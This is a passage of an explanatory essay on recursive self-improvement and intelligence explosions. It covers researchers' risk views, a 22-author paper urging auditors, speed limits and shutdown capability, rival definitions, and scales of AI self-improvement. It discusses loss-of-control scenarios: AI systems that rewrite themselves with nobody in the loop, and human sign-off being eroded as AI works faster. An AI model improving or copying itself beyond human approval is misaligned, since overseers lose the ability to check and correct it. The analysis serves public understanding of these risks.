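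Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, moved in the other direction. In March 2025 Hastings-Woodhouse cited him as thinking that runaway self-improvement was possible but a slow increase more likely. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had become more worried, but this does not show that he now expects a sudden takeoff, because people can also lose control of AI during a gradual one.

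### A warning with 22 authors

Chan and colleagues published the paper cited earlier for its estimates of how fast AI research could accelerate on September 28, 2026. Dong (2026), in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, counts 22 authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies today's neural networks; Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI; Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz; and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, and Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported on the paper the same day.

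Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. At the tenfold speedup in their main calculation, a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. As evidence that automation is under way, they cite Anthropic's report that in August AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But Anthropic measured this itself, and doing a quarter of the work may not mean AI produced a quarter of the progress.

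The authors do not predict that the explosion will happen. Olson lists the obstacles they concede: too little computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and training runs that take too long. They do argue that waiting for certainty would be a mistake, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". Their requests to governments fall into three groups:

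- To see what is happening, place auditors inside the leading companies and require reports on the pace of progress, the extent of automation and any use of AI in high-stakes research decisions.
- To be able to slow it down, set a speed limit on capabilities, build the means to shut down dangerous experiments and develop ways to verify international agreements before anyone needs them.
- To prepare everyone else, make emergency plans for cyberattacks, engineered diseases, mass job losses and a loss of control over AI.

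Someone who expects the process to stall could still support the reporting rules, since the reports would help test that expectation. A speed limit is harder to justify unless one believes that dangerous acceleration is at least fairly plausible.

According to Dong, Hinton wrote on October 3 that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon. The paper is good evidence that people at the top of the field take the possibility seriously, but not of how many others agree, because its authors are the people who chose to sign it.

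The survey, the interviews and the white paper each used a different definition, so together they don't necessarily show growing acceptance of the same idea.

| Source | What gets faster | What counts as an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Technology in general | More than ten times faster within five years, if AI does most research and development |
| Field and colleagues, 2025 | AI capabilities | Each AI builds a better one faster than before, and eventually needs no people |
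| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI progress | Years of progress in months or less |

Suppose automated researchers make three years of AI progress in six months, and then good ideas become scarce and progress returns to its normal pace. This would be an intelligence explosion by the white paper's definition. It would not be one by the definition in the interviews, because the process does not sustain itself, and probably not by the survey's, because medicine and manufacturing might hardly have changed.

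### How the same facts support opposite views

Better evidence may not bring agreement quickly. Toner and colleagues found at their July 2025 workshop that participants kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. The workshop report describes four:

- In an explosion, AI takes over a growing share of research, and the resulting speedup goes from 20% to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond.
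- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but the gains are too small to keep progress accelerating.
- Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the parts of the job that AI can't speed up limit the whole.
- In an expanding pie, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Optimists and sceptics about automation can each explain nearly any result in a way that fits their view. In 2025 the best models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. To a sceptic this suggested limited general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools and expect rapid improvement once someone fixed them. The optimist could also point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. The sceptic could answer that these tasks are the easiest to describe and check, so automating them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

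METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is also consistent with both an explosion and a plateau. An explosion would have to pass through a twofold speedup on the way to a tenfold one. But if AI did half of the work instantly and could not help with the rest, progress would also be twice as fast and, by Amdahl's law, could never get any faster.

Some observations could still help distinguish between the four pictures. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work, as they would in the expanding pie picture, and how much computing power companies devote to experiments designed mainly by AI. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that excelled at AI research would be good at anything else. Some thought it obviously would be, while others expected it to need a lot of new data and trial and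 error in each field.

Workshop participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for now. It is easier to agree that one is possible than that one is likely, particularly when people mean different things by the term.

### What is the "self"?

In the older literature, the "self" in "self-improvement" was a single program. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* gives Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine as the strictest version, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code if it can first prove that the change is beneficial. Classic arguments about AI risk added that any system with a goal would try to become more capable because this would help it reach the goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argued that the incentives are more complicated. For instance, a system that cared about its goal would have to worry, as its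 makers do, that an improved version might have a different goal.

By 2026, the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" often meant an entire company. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines the term as AI helping with its own research and development, which leads to better AI that can help even more. The paper uses "self" in a "purely structural way", according to a footnote. Anthropic's definition is much narrower. *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously", and adds that no such system exists yet.

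Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has used the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) more freely than the company has. In *Import AI 482*, he wrote that a Chinese test of how well AI can write low-level code for Huawei's chips would help China do "its own form of RSI". Faster chip code helps whoever trains the next model, but people still do most of the work of training it. Clark's usage could reasonably lead readers to conclude that China is close to achieving what Anthropic says does not exist yet.

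Forum writers noticed that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things, and proposed new names. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates "easy RSI", in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs, from "hard RSI", in which an AI redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. *recursive self improvement is three different things* adds the case where the model stays the same and only the software around it improves. That post calls this an improvement "of systems, not of minds" but still considers it dangerous, because it could produce powerful agents without a scientific breakthrough.

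In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. Models have recently improved most at tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training can reward success. Salvaggio argues that this progress does not give a model the other abilities it would need to improve itself, above all judging when to change direction. Every automatic loop replaces human judgment with some signal, and a loop with no source of variety amplifies its own output, like a microphone placed next to its speaker.

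Salvaggio's argument is strong against a loop with no outside input, and the failed NeurIPS papers support it. It is weaker against a company where people still choose the questions, because they supply variety and judgment. The objection therefore depends on what counts as the "self". If the staff are included, they provide the signal Salvaggio considers missing. But then "self" means very little, since companies that use their computers to design better computers have been improving themselves in this sense for decades.

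### Three uses and one test

Turing Post proposes three questions about any claim of self-improvement: what is being improved, who may choose the next change, and how anyone checks the result. Adding a fourth question, about speed, makes it possible to distinguish the three main uses of the term.

| Use | What improves | How fast | Who stays in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program rewrites itself | The program's own code and design | Possibly days or less | Nobody, once it has started |
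| An AI workforce speeds up a company's research | The next model | Years of progress in months, if the loop sustains itself | People who set goals and approve results, perhaps fewer each year |
| Engineers use AI to write code | The engineers' output | Somewhat faster, up to several times | Engineers, who make all the important decisions |

Suppose an AI system finds a method that halves the cost of training a model. The company's researchers test the method, approve it and use it for their next model.

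Someone who uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a program that rewrites itself would not apply the term to this. The system that found the method is unchanged, and the benefit goes to a successor that people decided to build. A Gödel Machine would have installed the change itself once it had proved the change was an improvement.

If recursive self-improvement means improvement by an AI workforce, whether a cheaper training method counts depends on what the company does with the savings. Training the same model for half the money doesn't count, but using the same money to train a better model completes one cycle if that model is also better at finding training methods. This is true even if humans approve the changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also allows for human approval, and points out that Good was already describing a feedback process in technology, which need not involve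 a program rewriting itself. In this respect, the workforce sense is closer to the original idea than the self-rewriting program that made it famous.

Anyone who counts engineers coding with AI as recursive self-improvement would have said it was happening before the researchers had tested anything. They would say so even if a person had thought of the method and AI had only written the code.

Researchers have tried to replace such yes-or-no answers with scales. Huxiu describes the five levels in *The Last AI Built by Humans*:

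1. AI carries out improvements that people have specified.
2. It looks for ways to improve by itself.
3. It decides which experience it needs to learn from.
4. It turns feedback from real use into lasting changes.
5. It changes the process of improvement itself, and its successors keep the changed process.

Huxiu places most current systems at levels 2 and 3. The training method in the example fits level 2 if it is simply an improvement that AI found. But training is also part of how AI systems improve, so one could argue for level 5 if the successor keeps using and revising the method. The scale measures what AI changes, and human approval doesn't clearly change the example's level.

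*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a model for mathematics and online search, uses a different scale, on which human approval is decisive. At level 3, AI manages routine work but people approve the consequential decisions, which fits the example exactly. In that project, AI reached level 4 for running experiments but stayed at level 2 for designing model architectures and learning algorithms, the work that produces new training methods.

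The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that work with images, defines level 3 as recursive self-improvement (RSI) itself, which requires a system to revise the mechanism that updates it. By this standard, several published methods that their authors call RSI belong at level 2, because they improve a system's skills or tools without changing its update mechanism.

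*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets the strictest standard, with a top level that requires independent, controlled evidence that improvement becomes more effective from one round to the next. A single approved training method could never meet it, however good the method was. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) applied this scale to a small system built to look for recursive improvement, a simulated robot run by a language model that could rewrite its own instructions. In five attempts, the rewritten instructions let the robot pass between 18 and 42 more of 99 test episodes than the original ones, so it had clearly improved itself. It also once rewrote its method for making improvements, but repeated runs could not show that the new method was any better, so the robot did not demonstrate verified recursive improvement.

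These differences matter for policy as well as vocabulary. In a statement that Field and colleagues quote, a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety demanded that no AI system "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The company in the example has obeyed that rule, and could keep obeying it through an entire intelligence explosion as long as someone approved each new method.

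The value of human sign-off depends on how fast AI finds new methods. If it finds one good method a month, researchers can spend a week checking it and lose little. If it finds one an hour, careful checking takes up nearly all the time, and the company has a strong reason to check less. One of the professors interviewed expected this, saying "the human will become the bottleneck, the companies will try to remove the humans".
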